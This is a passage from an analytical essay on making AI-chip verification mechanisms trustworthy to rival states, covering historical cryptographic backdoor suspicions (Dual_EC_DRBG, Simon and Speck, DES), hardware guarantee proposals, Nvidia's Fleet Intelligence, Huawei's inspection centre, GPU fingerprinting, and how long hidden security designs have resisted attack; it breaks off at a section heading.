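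A clear test from the regulator would help show whether the complaint is about security or leverage. If the regulator said what evidence would clear a chip, and then cleared a chip that met the standard, the security explanation would be much more credible. If each answer from Nvidia led to a new demand, or if the restrictions eased after a tariff deal with no change in the chips, the complaint would look like leverage. The open-ended request for "relevant supporting materials" is a poor sign, though it was only an opening request.

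Chinese institutions with secrets to protect are also building so much on Nvidia chips that they are probably not convinced Washington can read or disable them. A university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) relays a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices and other documents, which found $3.2 billion worth of computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. State-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments run some of these projects.

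This is limited evidence, however. A university purchasing office does not speak for the security services, and a cluster with no outside connection cannot receive a shutdown command or send data home. A buyer might accept the risk if the cluster stays isolated, but a verification device cannot stay isolated because it has to communicate with an inspector to be useful.

Whether Beijing really feared the H20 or wanted leverage matters for design policy, because openness can only remove a real fear. If Beijing wanted leverage, it would have found another complaint even if Nvidia had published every circuit of the chip. But that complaint would have been less convincing, and buyers in other countries could have judged it for themselves.

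Publishing a design also does not resolve objections to functions that the design openly includes. In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Durdu objects to putting tracking into the chip at all, and notes that American authorities have hidden trackers in shipments rather than in chips. Reading the tracker's source code will not change the mind of someone who holds that view.

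### A published standard with two unexplained numbers

Even a sincere inspector with the complete design may be unable to rule out a backdoor. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards institute, NIST, published in 2006. Encryption depends on numbers that an opponent cannot predict, so a flaw in the generator can expose everything that relies on it. Anyone could read the whole standard, but it did not explain where its two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, came from.

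A point on such a curve can be multiplied by a whole number to give another point. Computing the product is easy, but working backwards from the product to the number is infeasible. The generator uses this as follows:

1. It holds a secret number *s*, multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *t*, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
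3. It repeats the process, starting from *t*.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* could predict every later output of the generator after seeing about 32 bytes. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits of an output, which gives a short list of candidates for the point *tQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number.

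Nobody can calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and computed one point from the other. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA, which had written the method, of doing this, and studying the standard could not have shown whether it had. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, which the NSA has never admitted. NIST advised against using the generator that September and later removed it from the standard.

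The designers could easily have avoided the suspicion by running a published phrase through a standard scrambling function to derive *Q*. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation and confirmed that nobody could know *d*.

Someone else later exploited the weakness. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues worked out in 2016 that intruders had replaced that *Q* in Juniper's source code in 2012 with one they had chosen, which let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. An inspecting state that put a similar flaw into a verification device would face the same danger, because its rival might find the flaw and take it over.

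### Why reasons matter as well as text

The NSA next offered ciphers to the world in 2013, when it published Simon and Speck, two families designed for small devices. The United States proposed them as an international standard, and experts from other countries asked the agency to explain its design choices. The ciphers are short and simple, and academics could attack them freely but never broke the full versions. The joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission nevertheless rejected both in April 2018, after more than three years of argument.

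Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate in the process, and Atul Luykx recount the history in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families*. The paper that introduced the ciphers did not include a security analysis or explain the design choices. The NSA's team published an explanation in 2017, but it did not satisfy the critics. A participant in the final meeting told the news site WikiTribune that the American delegation had refused to provide the usual level of technical information.

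Some objections were about the designer. Joseph Menn reported for Reuters in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly countries, worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he did not trust the designers. The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, but the ciphers were still rejected. Later in 2018, however, ISO published standards for radio tags that include both ciphers.

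The proposal failed without anyone having to find a flaw, because the experts assumed that the NSA might know an attack that they did not. The cipher's specification is weak evidence against that possibility. A reason for each design choice is better evidence, because a reviewer can check whether the stated goal leads to that choice or whether another would have served as well.

Withholding reasons can also spoil a good design. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher of the 1970s, contained tables of numbers that IBM had designed with some involvement from the NSA, and neither would fully explain them. People suspected a backdoor for years. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had chosen the tables to resist a powerful attack, which outside researchers discovered only around 1990, and that IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. The tables made the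 cipher stronger. (Its key, on the other hand, really was too short.)

A clever designer can make up reasons for a design after the fact. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues imagined a saboteur who knows a secret attack that works on, say, one curve in a million. He cannot simply publish a weak curve, but he can try one innocent-looking recipe for generating curves after another, starting from the digits of pi or *e*, or from a cosine, and changing the scrambling function, until a recipe produces a weak curve. Then he publishes that recipe as the natural choice. A reviewer who sees only the finished explanation cannot tell how many other recipes the designer threw away.

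States can prevent this by making the choice together. To pick a constant, each could choose a random number and publish a digest that commits it to that number. Once all the digests were published, the states would reveal their numbers and combine them. If even one state had chosen honestly, no other could have steered the result.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most developed proposal for an AI chip mechanism that rivals could trust depends on this kind of openness. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, builds on an idea by co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. It proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", between it and the outside world. The processor could read everything going in and out and sign statements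 about it, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could no longer sign anything.

States could in principle get the same result from a neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether the host had complied. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all the major powers would trust, so they give the job to the device and therefore insist that its design be "fully open source and auditable". A human inspector can earn trust through a reputation or by answering to several governments, but states can judge a device only by its design and how it was built.

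They want the enclosure to hold even against a state that has read the plans, so they cannot rely on secrecy to delay an attack. They admit that this is hard but are confident that some version is feasible. Several technical problems remain unsolved, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

The design also partly addresses the host's fear of a kill switch. The circuit that responds to tampering would be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely. However, the processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to run certain work without a current licence, and it might block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could set the rules. Open source would let a host see exactly what such a rule did, but whether to accept it would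 still be a political decision.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion report, covers how the states would reach a design they all trusted. An international body would probably start with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology, then work towards a permanent one.

One option is to have experts from all sides review an existing design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the security modules and tamper-resistant packaging companies already sell would be good enough, although using them looks quick and cheap. Their makers plan for attackers weaker than a hostile state and rush to release new chips, and buyers are poorly placed to notice the compromises. The security parts are also often so entangled with the rest of a company's proprietary chip that other manufacturers could not copy them separately.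 Aarne and Petrie prefer to start from non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are designs for a root of trust, and seL4, the core of an operating system. They expect a patient, open process to make chips more secure as well as more trusted, contrary to what defenders of secrecy expect.

They do not think open source code is enough. Citing the suspicions about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, they want reviewers to go through every design choice, with a justification for each, to check that none had an ulterior motive, which is roughly what critics of Simon and Speck asked for. They concede that a sufficiently suspicious state might still refuse, and the example of the saboteur with his discarded recipes suggests that it would have some reason to.

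Rival states could instead design the device jointly from scratch. Their engineers would debate each choice before making it, and anyone who pressed for an unusual one would have to explain why the other options were unsuitable. The group could settle on choices that worried no major participant. This takes longer, and it requires rivals to work closely on security hardware, where each would learn something about how the other attacks and defends such devices.

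Aarne and Petrie would therefore use different methods for different parts. Reviewers can check firmware and the logical design of a processor after the fact, in some cases with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design does what its specification says. Nobody can check an enclosure in the same way, because physical protection depends on materials, glues, sensors and the ingenuity of attackers, and there is much less established science for judging whether a given layer is there for a good reason. They therefore think the enclosure most needs a joint design, even though its details are also what a smuggler would most want to know. Where states cannot cooperate even that far, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply overlapping components, so that neither has to trust the other's.

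## The case for publishing some parts and hiding others

Under partial disclosure, the designer publishes some parts of a security mechanism, or shows them to chosen inspectors, and hides the rest. This works best if a rival state does not need to see the parts most worth hiding from smugglers.

| Part | What hiding it gains against smugglers | Would a rival need to see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Almost nothing, because anyone with a chip can record its messages | Yes, to know what the messages could carry out of the building |
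| Keys | Everything, because whoever has a chip's secret key can answer for it from anywhere | No, but it would need to know who else might have a copy |
| Firmware | Some delay, until attackers copy it from a chip | Yes, including every update |
| Root of trust | Perhaps months of laboratory work on each new design | Yes, because every signed statement depends on it |
| Tamper sensors | Delay and ruined chips, because attackers have to find the sensors by setting them off | Yes, to rule out a hidden off switch and to judge how well they work |
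| Detection rules | A lot, and the regulator can change them | Only the definition of a breach |
| Choice of units to check | A lot, until the check takes place | No, if it can confirm that the choice was fair |

The regulator loses little by publishing the protocol. Ping-based verification depends on a secret key and the speed of light, and a smuggler can't change either by reading the specification. A rival state needs the specification to check that messages have no loosely defined fields, which could carry stolen data.

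Hidden detection rules cannot interfere with the host's chips. Two states with a treaty would have to agree on what counts as a breach, such as more than a certain number of missing chips. The inspector could still keep secret which pattern of late replies would lead it to request a visit.

The two sides can also easily settle which chips to check. Suppose a host has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them. An inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one moved chip (roughly 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the host sees the list early, it can bring the right chips back. The host may worry that the inspector will pick its most sensitive laboratory and call the choice random. Both sides can avoid these problems by drawing the list together just before the visit, with each committing to a random number before either reveals one.

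The goals of resisting smugglers and earning a rival's trust conflict mainly over the firmware, the root of trust and the tamper sensors. All three are in the chip or its packaging, where a hidden design delays smugglers but a rival would expect to find a backdoor. Firmware is the least difficult of the three because the maker can still correct it after the chips have shipped.

Published parts can also help people work out the hidden ones. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University studied the confidential computing features of Nvidia's H100, which encrypt a customer's data in transit and let the chip attest to its firmware. Nvidia has published overviews and some of the source code, but no detailed specification, and most of the relevant software is closed. The researchers added logging to Nvidia's open drivers, used modified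 libraries to watch the closed ones, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. This let them identify the small processors that start the chip securely, negotiate keys and produce attestations.

Some gaps remained in the researchers' account of the design. They could not be sure which of two security processors handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents named the other. They consider this harmless, since users have to trust both processors anyway. An incomplete account like this may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one way in, but a government trying to rule out a backdoor needs a complete one.

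### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has already practised partial disclosure, though for customers and American auditors rather than for a treaty. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in service that monitors the temperature, power use and faults of chips in a data centre. It promised that the agent, the program that runs on the customer's machines, would be open source and unable to change a chip's settings. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports that the company had been demonstrating its optional location feature in private.

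By March 2026, Nvidia had published the agent's source code as promised, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. In May it released the whole service, Fleet Intelligence, free of charge.

Some operators will have to use the service, which was optional at first. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November. Nvidia said the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, would let these neoclouds "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to operators that refuse.

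Customers who need the chips may not mind the closed parts. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved. A rival government would have more reason to ask what the closed parts do.

The integrity check, as Nvidia describes it, works like this:

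1. The chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
2. The agent collects this evidence and sends it to an attestation service that Nvidia runs.
3. The service compares the measurements with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can include it in a report.

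An outsider can audit the agent quite thoroughly. Anyone can read its source code, and Nvidia's *Usage* explains that an operator can run it in an offline mode that writes the collected data to local files. A customer could therefore check that the agent collects temperatures and serial numbers and does not copy the AI model running on the machine.

The layers beneath the agent are harder to check. Data from the chip passes through Nvidia's driver, a software library and a management program called DCGM before it reaches the agent, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* calls for a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. The chip's firmware is also closed. If it reported false measurements, the open agent would pass them on.

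Outsiders also cannot inspect what happens on Nvidia's servers. An auditor can use a free tool to check Nvidia's signature on an inventory report, but Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature proves only that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. Nvidia does not enter these signatures in a public log, so it could sign two conflicting reports about the same chips, and someone who saw only one could not detect the conflict. Nvidia says that the missing log does not weaken the check against the threats it has in mind, but those threats presumably do not include dishonesty by Nvidia itself.

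Location is the least transparent part. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the service estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based location services. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", which group machines by data centre, state or country, but does not explain how the position is calculated. In newer versions, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent supplies the zone label. The operator sets that label when enrolling the machine, so an auditor who relied on it would be trusting the operator.

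The signed integrity check is also available only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but it cannot attest them, so a smuggler with H200s would have no integrity check to defeat.

Publishing the agent's code gives smugglers very little. They control the machine it runs on, so they could study or alter a closed agent too. An operator can also unenrol a machine with one command, though this helps a smuggler only if nobody asks why the machine has disappeared from the dashboard. A wary government also gains little from an open agent, because it could already watch the program run on its own machines, and it still cannot read the firmware or see what the servers do.

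### Showing the hidden parts to a few inspectors

A maker can show the closed parts to chosen experts under strict confidentiality, as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment company, did in Britain. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff held British security clearances and searched the company's source code for weaknesses on Britain's behalf. From 2014 an oversight board led by British security officials supervised the work and published annual reports.

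In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. To confirm this, inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the company shipped. The two match only if both sides use the same tools and settings. Even then they may differ, because some tools insert the date or arrange the program differently on each run. The board's 2019 report found that Huawei used outdated tools, some of which had this problem, and kept poor track of which components went into which version. The centre later obtained matches for some products.

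The inspectors still learned a great deal. In one product they counted 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. That many copies are very hard to keep up to date, so old flaws can survive in some of them. The British officials concluded that the defects came from poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them. Nobody without the inspectors' access could have reached that judgement with much confidence. The finding is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and a careful saboteur would make a planted flaw look accidental.

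In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason it gave was a new American sanction that would force Huawei to replace many of its chips, and officials doubted they could vouch for the equipment after that change. They had inspected Huawei's existing designs for years, but this had not prepared them to approve new ones. An AI chip maker would have to expect the same difficulty, because it brings out a new generation every year or two.

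China has been the inspector in such an arrangement. In 2003, Microsoft agreed to let Chinese government experts examine the Windows source code, but in 2014 China barred the latest version, Windows 8, from new government computers. Although Beijing wanted access to the code, having it did not guarantee that Beijing would accept the product.

If Nvidia set up a similar centre for China, staff cleared by the Chinese government would read the firmware and the design of the root of trust. Even if Nvidia searched them at the door and forbade notes, they could remember a serious flaw, which may take only a sentence or two to describe. They would report to the Chinese government, and China receives most of the smuggled chips. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, so Nvidia might need the US government's permission.

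Having a neutral laboratory inspect the secret parts of the design would reduce the risk of leaks. Smartcard makers already show their full designs to authorised laboratories and still get credit for keeping them secret. For AI chips, though, Washington and Beijing would both have to trust the laboratory, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues doubt that such a neutral party exists. Confidential inspection therefore suits friendly or non-aligned buyers better than a rival.

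### Hardware from both sides

As a fallback, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply overlapping components. In a simple version, each AI chip would have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and a statement about the chip would count only if both had signed it. Neither bloc could then produce a false report alone. If all of one processor's outgoing messages also had to pass through the other, each could block anything that did not fit the agreed format. The blocs could nest their tamper-proof enclosures in the same way.

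This arrangement would let each bloc keep part of its design secret. A Chinese host would not need to know where the sensors are in an American enclosure if a Chinese layer around it controlled every wire in and out. Keeping the sensor locations secret would also help the inspector, because the host's engineers would already know how to open the Chinese layer and only the American one would be hard for them to get through.

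The chip would, however, need two sets of security hardware, which take up space, give off heat and slow the traffic passing through them. Engineers from rival states would also have to agree on how to connect the two sets. Failures would be more common because both processors have to work. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, about 2 percent of devices would fail, adding roughly 1,000 failures a year in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

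Duplication makes false reports harder, but either bloc's component could still shut the device down, by accident or on command. A processor could also leak secrets through the random number in its signatures. The blocs could prevent this by choosing a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. Even then, a hidden component might signal by varying its power draw, if the other side could measure the power supply.

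The second set of hardware does very little against smugglers. American regulators would not rely on a Chinese processor to detect diversion to China, so exporters would have no reason to pay for one until a treaty required it.

### Fingerprints in place of stored keys

The third arrangement does not rely on a stored key, which an attacker might extract. Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each chip by tiny differences that arise during manufacturing.

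The method fingerprints a chip by the order in which its parallel processing units reach a shared counter. A program has the units all try to read the counter and add one to it, and the number each unit reads shows its place in the order, which varies from chip to chip. The server sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so a smuggler cannot replay an old one. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later the server would send one of those seeds and check both the answer and how long it took.

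Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. With a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the closer match of two runs, they were right every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

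That is a promising start, but the 480 runs covered only 24 chips. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart, and a smuggler with a large stock could search it for a chip that resembles the one he wants to move. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not tested the method at scale. They also have not shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or travel, or that an attacker could not simulate a chip.

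Timing is a bigger problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, while moving a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen would add only about 26 milliseconds to the signal's round trip through fibre. A smuggler could hide that delay by making the program run 1 percent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip (running it above its normal speed). Tee and Happel recognise the danger in general terms. The method would need a much shorter program, or one that nobody could speed up even slightly, to locate a chip as well as a signed ping does.

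Registering the chips would also take time. One challenge a day for five years would use up 1,825 seeds. Recording each seed eight times, as in the experiment, would occupy every chip for nearly 12 hours before sale.

Fingerprinting would still require a secret, because the server needs a table of the expected answers, and anyone who steals the table can answer the challenges without the chip. With ordinary signatures, the server stores only public keys, which are useless to a thief. A rival host might also object that an inspector with the table could fabricate evidence that a chip had answered from the wrong place. But the host would no longer have to wonder whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the chip's secret key.

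Some fingerprinting programs would have to be secret, as well as the table. Tee and Happel published their code, but they suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who had beaten all the known ones would still fear "yet unseen functions". The maker would have to record every chip's answers to the unseen programs before selling it, then keep those programs hidden for years. A host would receive unfamiliar code from a rival and have to run it immediately, because inspecting it first would make the answer late.

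### Suspicion of whatever stays hidden

The main objection to partial disclosure is that a rival will suspect whatever the maker still hides. Each published part leaves fewer places for a backdoor, so suspicion concentrates on the rest. The maker can say it hides those parts only from smugglers, but a saboteur would say the same. A government can also complain about backdoors without identifying a particular flaw, as the H20 dispute showed.

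The objection is more serious when the hidden part could do more harm to the host. Hidden detection rules could at worst lead to an unfair accusation. If the protocol is open, the host can keep its own record of every message and use it to contest the accusation. If both sides draw the list of chips to inspect together, the host has even less to suspect.

Secret keys deserve more suspicion. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacturing, and only one processor on the chip can read it. The owner cannot tell whether a copy exists. Publishing the key would defeat its purpose, but the host could ask for a second key that the chip generates after delivery, while both sides watch. Each reply from the chip would then need signatures from both keys, so a copy of the factory key would not be enough to forge one. The host would still have to trust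 the circuit that generates the second key, so the scheme still depends on the root of trust.

The objection succeeds for the root of trust and the firmware. Either could read data, falsify statements or stop the chip, and publishing the other parts would not rule that out. The maker would have to disclose both to satisfy a rival, but it might not lose much by doing so. In the smartcard example, hiding the design added 4 points to an attack that already scored 24. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft helped to found the open-source root of trust Caliptra in 2022, so leading chip companies evidently see some use in a published root of trust.

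Tamper sensors are the hardest case, because hiding them may bring the greatest benefit but they can also do real damage. A designer could limit the damage by connecting the sensors only to the memory that holds the verification keys. A hidden trigger could then erase the keys but could not stop the AI chip or send out data. The host could check the few wires involved without learning where every sensor is. The states would have to agree in advance that erased keys lead to a visit and do not count as proof of cheating, because otherwise a false alarm could lead to an accusation.

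That deals with the host's fear of sabotage, but under mutual verification China would also be an inspector. It would have to rely on the same devices in American data centres, where the Americans who designed the secret sensors would be best placed to defeat them. China would have good reason to refuse even if every sensor was harmless. It might accept secret sensors only if each side designed the ones that guard devices on the other's territory, so that only the inspector knew their weaknesses.

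## How long hidden designs have held out

According to a well-known theoretical result, hiding a design does not delay attacks in the long run, because it hinders the people who want to fix its flaws as much as the people who want to exploit them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, derived this in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) from statistics on how software becomes more reliable with testing. The result challenges supporters of secrecy, who expect it to delay attacks, but Anderson did not think it settled the argument. It holds only under ideal conditions, and chips depart from them in several ways, some of which favour secrecy and some openness.

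### Why secrecy might make no difference

Testers find the most obvious flaws first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In a large system luck averages out, and after *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next hour exposes a flaw is about

*K* / *t*

where *K* depends on how well the programmers wrote the system in the first place. If *K* is 1, a system that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours.

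Now suppose that hiding the design makes each flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours of testing then find only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would with the design in hand. An attacker who could read the design would find the remaining flaws at a rate of λ*K*/*t*, but attackers can't read it, so they work λ times more slowly and the rate is *K*/*t* again. If λ is 5, 10,000 hours of blind testing find as many flaws as 2,000 hours with the design. An attacker with the design would then break the system in about 2,000 hours, but one without it would need five times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same as for an open design.

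*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson's later version of the argument, assumes that the system has enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent and follow the same statistical pattern, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as it comes to light. Anderson compares the result to a theorem that all well-behaved types of auction raise the same amount under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums, but the theorem is useful because it helps people see which differences to look for.

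### Where chips differ

The equivalence depends on outsiders doing most of the testing without seeing the design. That is realistic for popular software, where tens of thousands of trial users soon do more testing than the maker's staff. A chip's root of trust probably gets most of its testing from the maker's engineers and hired laboratories, who have the plans, so secrecy doesn't hinder their work. In that case attackers find flaws at a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*), and the hidden design has the advantage.

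Publishing the design would bring in outside reviewers. If they add *u* hours of testing before the chip ships, attackers find flaws in the open design at a rate of *K*/(*t* + *u*), so the open design is safer only if *u* is more than (λ − 1) times *t*. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 4, the outsiders would have to do more than three times as much testing as the maker. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, who Anderson says find testing boring. But an hour of testing by a hostile outsider may find more flaws than an hour by an evaluator the maker pays.

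The hidden design keeps this advantage only until attackers work it out. After that, λ is 1, attackers find flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*, and the open design is safer because it has had more review. Anderson also warns that people can often reverse-engineer hardware, even hardware meant to be tamper-proof, with "surprisingly little effort", so λ may be low for some chips from the start.

The assumption that the maker fixes every flaw immediately does not hold for the silicon of chips already on the market. This favours reviewing the design before the chips are sold and keeping it secret afterwards.

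The averages are also a poor guide to a root of trust, which is small enough to have one serious flaw or none. Flaws may also resemble each other, so that finding one leads to the rest. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors. Few people outside the payments industry had examined these processors before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and Anderson judged that they had made the technology largely ineffective.

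Secrecy can also weaken the maker's motive to fix flaws. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

### The record

The formula does not determine how large λ is for a given product or how hard anyone will try to break it, but real products give some idea of both.

| What the defender hid | From whom | How long it lasted | How the secret got out | What that cost the defender |
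|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers in server shipments | Smugglers | Unknown for AI chips; the tactic dates back to at least 1985 | Resellers found trackers and warned each other | Probably some lost leads; no figures are public |
| Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter | Miners | Under a month at first; the revised version took 12 months to fall completely | Nvidia's own mistake, then outside work; hackers also reportedly stole the algorithm | No fix for cards already sold, but little harm by the end |
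| MIFARE Classic card cipher | Card forgers and rival makers | At most 10 years against rivals, about 14 against the public | Reverse engineering | Doubts about a $3 billion transit system |
| TETRA police radio ciphers | Eavesdroppers and outside experts | About 26 years | Three researchers extracted them from a radio | Users of the weakest cipher had to update or replace it |
| Bank PIN processors (obscure more than secret) | Thieves | Roughly 15 years | Researchers published attacks | The processors lost most of their value as protection |
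| Start-up code of the Nintendo Switch | Pirates and hobbyists | Under 14 months | Hobbyists found a flaw | No fix for consoles already sold |
| Security processor of the Xbox One | Pirates and hobbyists | Over 12 years | A researcher presented a physical attack | Little, because the console was obsolete |

The closest example to chip smuggling is the location trackers that US authorities secretly put in some shipments of AI servers, which Reuters reported in August 2025. They tracked only "select shipments under investigation", according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers, according to people in the supply chain cited in The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

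Smugglers knew about the tactic. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another source had seen videos of resellers removing them. In August 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of two people accused of shipping AI chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. An affidavit in the case quotes a message telling one of the two to check for a tracker and "look for it carefully".

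Trackers can keep working after smugglers learn of them, because the authorities secretly choose a new shipment and hiding place each time. If smugglers have a 90 percent chance of finding each tracker, they have only about a 35 percent chance of finding all ten in ten shipments that contain one each. A chip's circuits don't have this advantage, since every copy is the same. Hidden trackers also cause trouble for manufacturers. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's reply to the report: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

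### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has tried to restrict how buyers use its chips. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia's head of communications as saying that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

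Less than a month after launching the RTX 3060, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lacked part of the code limiting Ethereum mining. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and Nvidia could not stop people from sharing copies (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). It could correct the mistake only on new cards, which it planned to ship from mid-May. Even so, Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, judged that the limiter had "largely held up" because several of its checks still worked.

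Miners got around the revised limiter in stages. By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had recovered 70 percent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. It recovered the rest on most models in May 2022, which Tom's Hardware confirmed by testing the software in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. In the meantime, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, and TechSpot reported leaked messages indicating that the group had the limiter's algorithm. Nvidia put a third version on two cards launched in 2022, and NiceHash soon recovered 90 percent of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

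Even an imperfect limiter cost miners money. A card that ran at 50 percent for three months and 70 percent for the next nine lost the equivalent of 4.2 months of mining, about a third of the year's total. At the $5 a day that an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn in March 2021, the loss was about $640, nearly twice the card's list price of $329. Some miners lost less because they used the spare capacity to mine a second currency. By May 2022 graphics card prices were falling fast, and in September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter had lasted for most of the time Nvidia needed it.

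### A fare card and a police radio

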